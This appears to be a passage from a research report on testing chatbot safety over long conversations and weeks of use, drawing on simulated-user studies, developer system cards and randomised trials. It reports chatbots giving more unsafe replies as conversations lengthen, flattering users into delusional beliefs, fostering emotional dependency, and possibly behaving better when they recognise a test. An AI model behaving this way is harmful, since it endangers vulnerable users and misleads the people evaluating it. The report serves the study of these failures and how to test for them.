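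On single messages about the same topic, Fable 5.1's replies were harmless 99.3% of the time. The two tests use different messages, and a conversation offers many chances to fail, so length alone can't explain the gap between 99.3% and the multi-turn figure of 60%. But the single-message result alone gave no reason to expect the multi-turn one. With the app's instructions, the multi-turn figure rose to 94%, so testers also need to run the model as people will use it.

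Anthropic's reviewers saw the model relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation, and the company lists holding to a judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement. It also acknowledges "relatively thin coverage" of tasks with very long trajectories in its automated behavioural audit, which tests the model for misaligned behaviour in many simulated situations. For some very rare behaviours, Anthropic thinks no feasible number of investigations would be enough.

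The card for Claude Fable 5.2 includes at least one test in which people worked on long tasks with the model. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 32 participants used the less restricted Mythos version on one of two scientific scenarios, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. The test was meant to measure how much the model could help with dangerous science, so it does not show how the model treats a distressed user after many hours.

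OpenAI draws more on real use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, its tests include difficult requests from ChatGPT traffic and from people hired to attack the model. In some, the danger is clear only from the wider context. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of the company's coding agent, Codex. That many tasks is enough to find fairly rare failures in ordinary coding work. The simulation's usefulness for judging very long runs depends on how many of the tasks were long. If one in 1,000 were, there would be about 54, and finding no failures among them would leave an upper bound of about 5.4% on their failure rate.

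OpenAI also tests for some harms that build up over time. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for avoiding emotional reliance rises from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. The replies changed a lot, but the score doesn't show whether people who talk to the newer version every day become less reliant on it. OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that its new model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

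On 9 September 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card to warn that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The warning applies to all of these tests.

### Which uses get too little testing

Ordinary short chats get plenty of testing. Most conversations in WildChat have only one turn, so a five-turn test is longer than most of them. Deliberate misuse also gets considerable testing from both human and simulated attackers, and many of these tests have more than one turn.

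Tests most clearly fall short on long conversations with people who mean no harm. Brooks, for example, had no forbidden goal that a tester could write into a script. Tests of 12 turns with a user who is losing touch with reality come closer, but at least three-quarters of the messages in the harmed users' logs came later than that. This gap is more serious because OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

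Tests cover repeated use over weeks even less. None of the tests described here follows the same user across sessions with the memory feature on. The harmed users spent much of their time with chatbots on frequent return visits, so testing longer single conversations would cover only part of that use.

For coding agents, OpenAI's 54,000 tasks suggest good coverage of typical work by its own staff. But Anthropic's admission about long trajectories suggests poor coverage of the longest runs, in which people check the agent's work least often.

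Tests don't have to match the distribution of use. Long sessions may account for half of all turns but less than half of the harm, since many of them are people doing their jobs. If the hazard is highest in the first few turns, short tests should also get most of the budget. But a developer can only find out whether it is by running enough long sessions to measure the hazard. A few hundred would be a small share of its tests, and it would learn far more from them than from five.

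We can't tell how large the shortage is without the missing figures. A developer could provide much of what is missing by publishing, for each test, how many trials reached each length and what share of real sessions reach it.

### What laws and codes ask for

Few rules address length of use, and those that do mostly require reminders rather than tests. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs. Operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York requires companies to remind adult users of AI companions every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

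At Brooks's pace of about 17 exchanges an hour, the first reminder would arrive after about 50 exchanges. SB 243 does not require operators to test how the chatbot behaves by that point. They must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will count the cases where the procedure worked as intended, but not the conversations where the chatbot failed to recognise the danger.

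The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more requirements for developers before release. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to evaluate them for several severe risks, including harmful manipulation, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. The evaluations should also match the context in which people are expected to use the model. A regulator could reasonably argue that this includes long conversations, but the code sets no minimum number of turns, hours or users.

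The FDA could go further for products marketed as treatments for an illness. In November 2025, one of its advisory committees discussed mental-health devices based on generative AI, using the example of a chatbot that treats depression. A company selling such a product as a medical device may have to show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective, and the FDA can ask how long those trials should follow patients. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot makes no medical claim, so it has no such obligation, even if some users talk to the chatbot about their depression every day for a year.

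## Testing with simulated long conversations

A developer can find out how its model behaves at turn 200 without waiting for a real person to get that far, by having a second language model play the user. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a set of user profiles. Each describes who the user is, what they want from the chatbot and how they write.
2. Let the simulated user and the tested model exchange messages until they reach a set depth. Repeat this several times for each profile, because the replies vary.
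3. Have a judge, usually a third language model, label every reply as safe or unsafe.
4. For each depth, plot the share of replies that the judge labelled safe, known as the safe-response rate.

The plotted line can rise again if the model recovers from a failure, but a survival curve never rises. Testers can draw both from the same labels if they let each conversation continue after its first unsafe reply.

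### A hostile user over 51 turns

Salmani and Lewis ran this procedure for many more turns than the usual handful. They tested three models with public weights: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each conversation began with a harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A copy of the tested model played a user who pursued the request throughout, and Llama Guard 4, an automated safety classifier, labelled every reply.

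Their measure of depth counts messages from both the user and the model. The request is at depth 0, the model's first reply at depth 1 and the user's next message at depth 2, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

In a short experiment, the model generated two replies to the request, the simulated user answered each in two ways, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. This produced 2,048 paths, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each pairing of model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they could not continue to depth 101, and their long experiment followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each pairing.

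| Model | Request | Safe at first reply (depth 1) | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

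On average, the safe-response rate fell by 47 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 19 over the next 45. Most of this decline would have shown up in a six-turn test, but almost none in a one-turn test. Between 56% and 85% of the long conversations had an unsafe reply at depth 101, so at least that share had an unsafe reply at some point.

The results cover only two requests. If the 2,500 conversations in a pairing are independent, they measure the rate for that request to within about two percentage points, but they are little evidence of how the model would treat a third request. The first-turn figures are also uncertain, because each tree in the short experiment has only two first replies. Even if all 20 first replies from ten trees are safe, the failure rate could be as high as 14%.

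Salmani and Lewis used a single automated judge and did not check its labels against human ones. The models they tested are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and few real users spend 51 turns pursuing one forbidden goal. They call their results a proof of concept and do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because turns, hostile text and the model's own replies accumulated together.

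### Vulnerable users

A test for users like Allan Brooks, who meant no harm, needs different profiles. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists helped write its 30 user profiles, which combine five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

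A judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Conversations stopped once they failed, leaving only the safer ones running, so earlier failures cannot explain the rise. But the simulated user was told to look for a failure, so some of the rise may come from its growing pressure on the chatbot. Simulated users with no vulnerability received less concerning replies. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok.

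To check the judge, the researchers collected 488 ratings of individual exchanges from 27 clinicians. The correlation between the judge's score and a clinician's was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect, compared with only 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one clinician, which is a low standard when clinicians disagree this much. If 0.41 is a fair measure of their reliability, even the average score of a very large panel would have a correlation of only about 0.64 with any one member's score. Agreement was better for whole conversations, at 0.73 on a similar scale, but the psychiatrist who rated those co-wrote the study.

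The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the results do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. SIM-VAIL deliberately searches for failures, so to estimate that rate, a developer would have to weight its results by how common each kind of user is.

A small pilot presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested whether a developer could interrupt the build-up. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Each user talked to a chatbot that received regular "grounding" prompts, one that received a single safety instruction, and one that received neither. Automated judges then scored how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

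Regular grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. The single instruction did about as well, and the margin of error makes a difference of more than 0.2 points between the two unlikely. Repeating the reminder therefore seems to add little over 12 turns. The pilot was too short to show whether the single instruction would lose its effect over 200 turns.

### Continuing a conversation from a late point

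If a long transcript already exists, a tester can skip the simulated user. The tester gives the model the transcript up to some late user message, treats the earlier replies as the model's own, and scores the model's next reply. This takes far less compute than simulating 200 turns to see one reply, and the user's messages can come from a real person.

In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the people who had reported harm and had each model reply to every user message in them. They scored each reply and then discarded it, so a bad reply never affected the next turn. The method therefore can't show whether a model's own replies would make things worse over several turns.

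This kind of testing may also understate the risk. When the researchers gave GPT-4o excerpts from conversations that had mostly come from GPT-4o, 50.3% of its new replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers deliberately picked bad excerpts, and new replies will usually look better than the ones picked. But the app may also have given the original model instructions or memories that the test left out.

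In *Protecting well being of users*, Anthropic compares results from single messages, simulated conversations and continued real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Simulated conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
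| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The single-message results differ by less than two points, while the results for continued conversations differ by 55. A developer who saw only the first column would have thought the models were about equally safe. The continued conversations came from older Claude models that had sometimes handled them badly, so the last column measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes.

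Recovery was much rarer in a similar test of flattery. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%, although both had done very well when a simulated user tested them for flattery. Anthropic had not selected the conversations in the recovery test for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic also suggests that it had trained Opus 4.5 to push back less, because users can find frequent pushback excessive.

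### Models that became safer with length

Some models improve as a conversation grows. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same conversation history, in which a researcher played a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The history had 116 turns by their count and about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They then sent 12 test messages, for example about stopping psychiatric medication, with none of the history, the first 50 turns or all of it. Raters judged the replies without knowing which model had produced each one.

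GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, so even a one-turn test would have revealed the risk. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew, and the safer models sometimes acknowledged mistakes in earlier replies. The study used one invented history and mostly one reply per condition, but it shows that the same transcript can make one model worse and another better.

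*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a man who gradually becomes psychotic. Only two models had begun to describe his experiences in clinical terms by the fifth message. Nine more did so later, six of them after day 20, and four never did. A five-message test could not have distinguished those nine from the four. Models that recognised the problem also did not always respond well. Both versions of GPT-5.1 settled on a clinical view but never advised the man to step back from the chatbot, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, which the researchers considered premature.

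These improvements are compatible with the steep declines that Salmani and Lewis found. Their user's request was plainly harmful from the start, so later messages added pressure but not much new evidence of danger, whereas a user who is slowly becoming unwell gives the model more evidence with every message. The content of the extra messages may therefore matter as much as the model in determining whether the safe-response rate rises or falls as a conversation gets longer. The rate can also stay flat. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, about 68% of conversations that began with a violation had another at turn 2, and the share was about the same at turns 3 and 4.

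### Results for recent models

DelusionEval also tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have successors. In the main test, which used conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of its replies, far fewer than GPT-4o. The share rose when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. Newer or larger models did not always perform better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic feelings or otherwise played up the relationship in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

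Developers' own reports also show mixed results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions in its app largely dealt with the problem. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more bad replies to single harmful requests than recent models did, but performed about the same as Mythos 5 over multiple turns. Results on single requests and on multi-turn conversations can therefore change separately from one release to the next.

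OpenAI described a partial remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), nine months after acknowledging that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A separate model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation.

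In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When risks were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates of safe responses before or after these improvements. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave most of these conversations unsafe.

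The rate of safe responses rose by half and cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 67% before the increase. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the rate in ordinary use was probably much higher. Yet seven months earlier, the company had reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. The two tests evidently differed a great deal, and without seeing the conversations or knowing their lengths, outsiders can't tell which test is closer to real use.

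### Why behaviour might drift

One proposed explanation is that the model gives less weight to its original instructions as more text follows them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model strayed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. The experiment's researchers suggested fading attention as a cause but did not establish it. Fading attention to instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o became much worse even though Nicholls and colleagues gave it no special instructions.

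A model may also continue in the direction of its own earlier replies. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues took a conversation, replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower on average than in an unchanged copy, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. Because the two versions differed at first by only one reply, this is good evidence of cause and effect, though the change is small. In DelusionEval, an extra 100 messages of history still raised delusional behaviours by about four percentage points after the researchers adjusted for similar behaviour in earlier replies, so something else must also contribute.

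Another candidate for testing is a model's tendency to give in to the user. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. This reduced the models' accuracy and their ability to resist wrong suggestions by an average of up to 30%. When models had at first declined to answer, they accepted wrong suggestions almost as readily as correct ones.

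Such agreement can mislead even a careful user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users over 100 rounds. Almost none became firmly convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it always flattered them. Because this is a mathematical model, it shows that rational users can be misled, but not how often this happens.

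*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed in that role when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate experiment, models further from the role were more likely to answer a harmful question.

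The user's latest message predicted how far the model was from its usual role much better than it predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that fifteen turns of emotional disclosure would matter more than 200 turns of debugging, and that testers might reach the same state quickly with the right messages. But in a real conversation, the user may write such messages only because of what the chatbot wrote earlier.

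A tester can separate some of these causes by keeping the final user message fixed and changing what comes before it. The message can follow no earlier text, unrelated text of the same length, the real history, or the real history with the worst replies replaced. If unrelated text does as much damage as the real history, length itself is the problem. *ContextEcho* (2026) used this kind of comparison with filler text to study coding sessions, and also found that summarising the context did not reliably undo the drift.

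### Checking the simulated user

Simulated users drift out of character, although they don't get tired as people do. According to *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after a single exchange. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes this to the training that makes models good assistants, which also makes them agreeable and less varied. Some models refuse the role entirely, as one did in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) when it had to play a child asking about sensitive subjects.

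Drift of this kind may have affected Salmani and Lewis's results. As their conversations went on, Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the tested model's replies got worse. They take this as a sign that growing hostility from the user does not explain the decline. It could also mean that the simulated user was drifting out of its role. If so, a more consistent simulated user might have drawn out even more unsafe replies.

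The simplest check is to have people read a sample of the simulated user's messages. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) did this for 100 messages and found that 96% followed the instructions. That rate is good for a short test, but if each message independently had a 4% chance of departing from the profile, 87% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one departure. Testers should therefore sample late messages separately, as *Point of Order* (2025) did when it compared simulated speakers' early and late turns. They can also ask the simulated user the same questions about its beliefs at several points in the conversation to see whether the answers still fit the profile.

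Even a simulated user that behaves consistently may be the wrong choice, because a chatbot's results can depend on the user. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly with the eager truth-seeker in Spiral-Bench, a public test of delusional conversations, but quite well with the users in *AI induced psychosis*. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 when GPT-5 replaced Claude models as both the simulated user and the judge. That was still the lowest score of the nine chatbots, so the top of the ranking was more stable than the score. A developer should use at least two models to play its users, and report the results separately.

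### Checking the judge

Automated judges can miss failures that develop over several turns. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with people who read every transcript from a food-ordering agent. In one batch, the judge found two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 rounds, it flagged none, while people found 23 defects. It detected faults within a single reply, such as the wrong language, but missed those that depended on earlier turns, such as an order that no longer matched the customer's request. Its scoring guide had no category for such faults, so the judge might have caught more of them with a better guide.

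Judges also raise false alarms, and a longer history can make these more frequent. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge labelled 855 replies from agents without memories of earlier tasks and 855 from agents with them, and people then checked the labels. They found 83 unsafe replies without memory and 177 with it, while the reported error rates imply that the judge flagged about 115 and 287. The true share of unsafe replies therefore rose by 11 percentage points, but the share the judge flagged rose by about 20, because it wrongly flagged about 5% of safe replies without memory and 17% with it.

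If a judge's errors grow with depth in the same way, a plot of safe replies will slope downwards too steeply, or even slope downwards when the model hasn't changed. The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies at each depth, then correct the judge's figure for that depth:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

For the agents with memory, the judge flagged 34% of replies, caught 99% of the failures and had a false-alarm rate of 17%. The formula gives a failure rate of (0.34 − 0.17) / (0.99 − 0.17), or 21%, which matches what people found. The sample that people check must include replies that the judge passed, or they can't estimate how many failures it missed.

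An LLM judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance. Medicine is also a regulated field, so Salmani and Lewis's medical results, which were worse than their weapons results, may also be less reliable.

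### Checking whether the test resembles real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user. SIM-VAIL's judge looked for signs that models had recognised the test and found none, and clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But the judge could only detect recognition that showed in a model's replies, and the conversations had at most ten turns. Real transcripts can also contain clues that they are being used in a test. The software that removed names from DelusionEval's transcripts sometimes inserted full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

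A stronger check is to give the tested model a mixture of real and simulated conversations, matched for topic and length, and ask it which are which. If it can tell them apart, good behaviour in the simulated ones is weaker evidence of good behaviour with real users. The developer should then rely more on continued real conversations and compare their failure rate with that of the simulated ones.

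The test should also use the product that people use. Most researchers access a model through its API, the connection for software developers, which leaves out much of what the app adds. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had people copy a simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT app by hand for 20 turns and compared the results with the API. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app, though the difference was smaller, so testers can't assume that API results overstate harmful behaviour.

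In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive when tested through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. A developer that changes a model after testing it therefore needs to rerun at least some of the long conversations.

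## Trials with people over weeks and months

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether daily use makes people lonelier, more dependent or more certain of false beliefs. Simulated conversations can't show this. In a trial, researchers randomly assign some people to use the chatbot and others to use it less, differently or not at all.

### Choosing a comparison group

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Larger trials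 have found effects half that size or less.

One of these trials, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters with a flattering, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used none. Including both a neutral chatbot and a group without one let the researchers separate the effect of flattery from the effect of using any chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, so a trial that measured only hours of socialising would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

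Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and a gap remained two weeks after the trial. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so their estimate of this much smaller effect is imprecise.

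The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI. This suggests that months of use may matter more than daily minutes, although people chose both themselves.

In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for measured differences between those who stayed and those who left, but unmeasured differences could still have biased them.

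### Five strengths of one behaviour

A trial can also vary the dose, such as minutes of use per day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a different dose: how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, confides in the user and claims to have had experiences of its own.

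The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in the open model Llama-3.1-70B that produces this behaviour. They added or subtracted it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (very warm). When a chatbot's manner is set by written instructions, users can often persuade it to change, which would spoil the experiment, but the altered model kept its assigned manner when the researchers simulated such requests.

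The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults for 21 sessions over four weeks, with a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. It randomly assigned which strength they got, whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot received notes on their earlier conversations. A separate trial gave another 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them about a month later.

In the first session of the main trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Developers often train models on people's preferences between single replies, and those preferences would overstate how much users will like a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month.

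Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as they found it less appealing. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings rose by an average of about two points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so attachment may not have built up steadily. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

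The effects on appeal and attachment were largest at moderate strength, around +0.5, and smaller at +1. A developer that tested only the two extremes would have missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28. A developer could place a new model on this curve within hours, without another month-long trial, but only roughly, because the scores come from an automated judge reading single replies, while the curve comes from a month of conversations with a different model.

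Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable gain in wellbeing. The average difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. This rules out a large average effect, but not serious harm to a few people. If emotional health fell by three standard deviations in 1% of users and didn't change in anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.03, which is within that margin.

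People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Without a randomised group that used no chatbot, the trial can't show whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy conversations did some good.

About 23% of participants became sadder each week about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Warm chatbots discussing emotions produced one more such case for every 11 people than cold chatbots discussing policy. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trends, so even a tiny change counts, and these are not clinical cases of addiction.

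### What a single session failed to show

Several effects appeared after four weeks but not in the single-session trial. The point differences in the table are between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

| Outcome | After four weeks | Single-session trial |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | 5.8 points higher | No clear effect (1.3 points) |
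| Belief that AI is conscious (0 to 100) | 4.9 points higher | No clear effect (0.9 points) |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot, across the five strengths | Varied with strength | No clear variation |
| Emotional health, emotional topics compared with policy | 0.06 standard deviations worse | No clear effect |

The single-session trial had 1,506 participants, just over the total recommended in E1, the drug regulators' guideline. Under the FDA's advice on single-dose studies, however, such a trial would not count towards that total. A developer that had run only this trial could have reported a large, well-designed study with no effect on any of these outcomes.

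The comparison between the trials has two weaknesses. People were not randomly assigned to the trials, only to a version of the chatbot within each. The single-session group answered most of these questions about a month after their conversation, while the other group answered straight after their last one, so some effects of a single session may have faded before they were measured.

The goodbye choice avoids the timing problem, because both groups made it just after talking to the chatbot. Participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye or end the study at once. In the four-week trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had a single session. Many people who used the coldest version also said goodbye, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not clearly differ on average.

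### The top tenth of users in OpenAI's trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice).

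On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. The trial had no group without AI, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the trial. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but they may no longer have been comparable if people dropped out because their version didn't suit them.

The researchers ranked participants by total time with ChatGPT and divided them into tenths. The top tenth, about 98 people, socialised less by the end and had become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is one of the few trial findings about the heaviest users, but it does not show that heavy use caused the changes.

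Participants were randomly assigned how they talked to ChatGPT and what about, but they chose how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. Someone who went through a break-up during the month might have both talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer friends. Growing dependence could also have caused heavier use rather than resulted from it. The most common combination in the top tenth was the engaging voice with free choice of topic, so these people also differed from the rest in the kind of chatbot they had. Across all participants, time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much socialising changed.

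A similar problem affects the finding that voice users did better than text users who spent the same amount of time. The voice versions led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal time partly undoes the random assignment. Comparing everyone assigned to a version with everyone who was not, regardless of time spent, gives a fairer estimate of that version's effect.

Minutes of use are also an incomplete measure of dose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed what appears to be the same group of 981 people. Participants shifted towards preferring AI over humans for discussing personal matters, but only when the conversations turned personal.

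OpenAI also examined heavy users of its ordinary service. Phang and colleagues selected anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode by messages sent on any one day. For up to three months, they followed about 6,000 of these users who mostly spoke English. They used automated classifiers to search the conversations for behavior such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

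Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed most of the signs. For each sign, the 10% of users who showed it most did so regularly, in a few cases in more than half of their conversations. A tester who samples people only by how much they use a chatbot would therefore still find mostly unemotional conversations, and would need to sample by type of use as well. Over time, most users changed little or showed fewer signs, but a small group showed more. OpenAI could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused these changes.

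### A year with Character.AI

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 existing users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots that play characters. About 12 months later, it surveyed 439 of them again. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. Those who used them more at the second survey reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they also spent less time with other people.

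The study did not assign anyone to use chatbots, so it can't show that chatbots reduced wellbeing. It also measured time with other people only once, in the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have seen fewer friends and turned to chatbots as a result. Chatbot use in the first survey had no clear direct link with wellbeing a year later, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weak.

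The 63% drop-out rate makes the results harder to interpret. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. They account for roughly 700 of the 743 people lost, so nearly everyone the researchers could still reach took part again. Those who dropped out differed from those who returned, even though leaving a survey website has no obvious connection with chatbots. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing.

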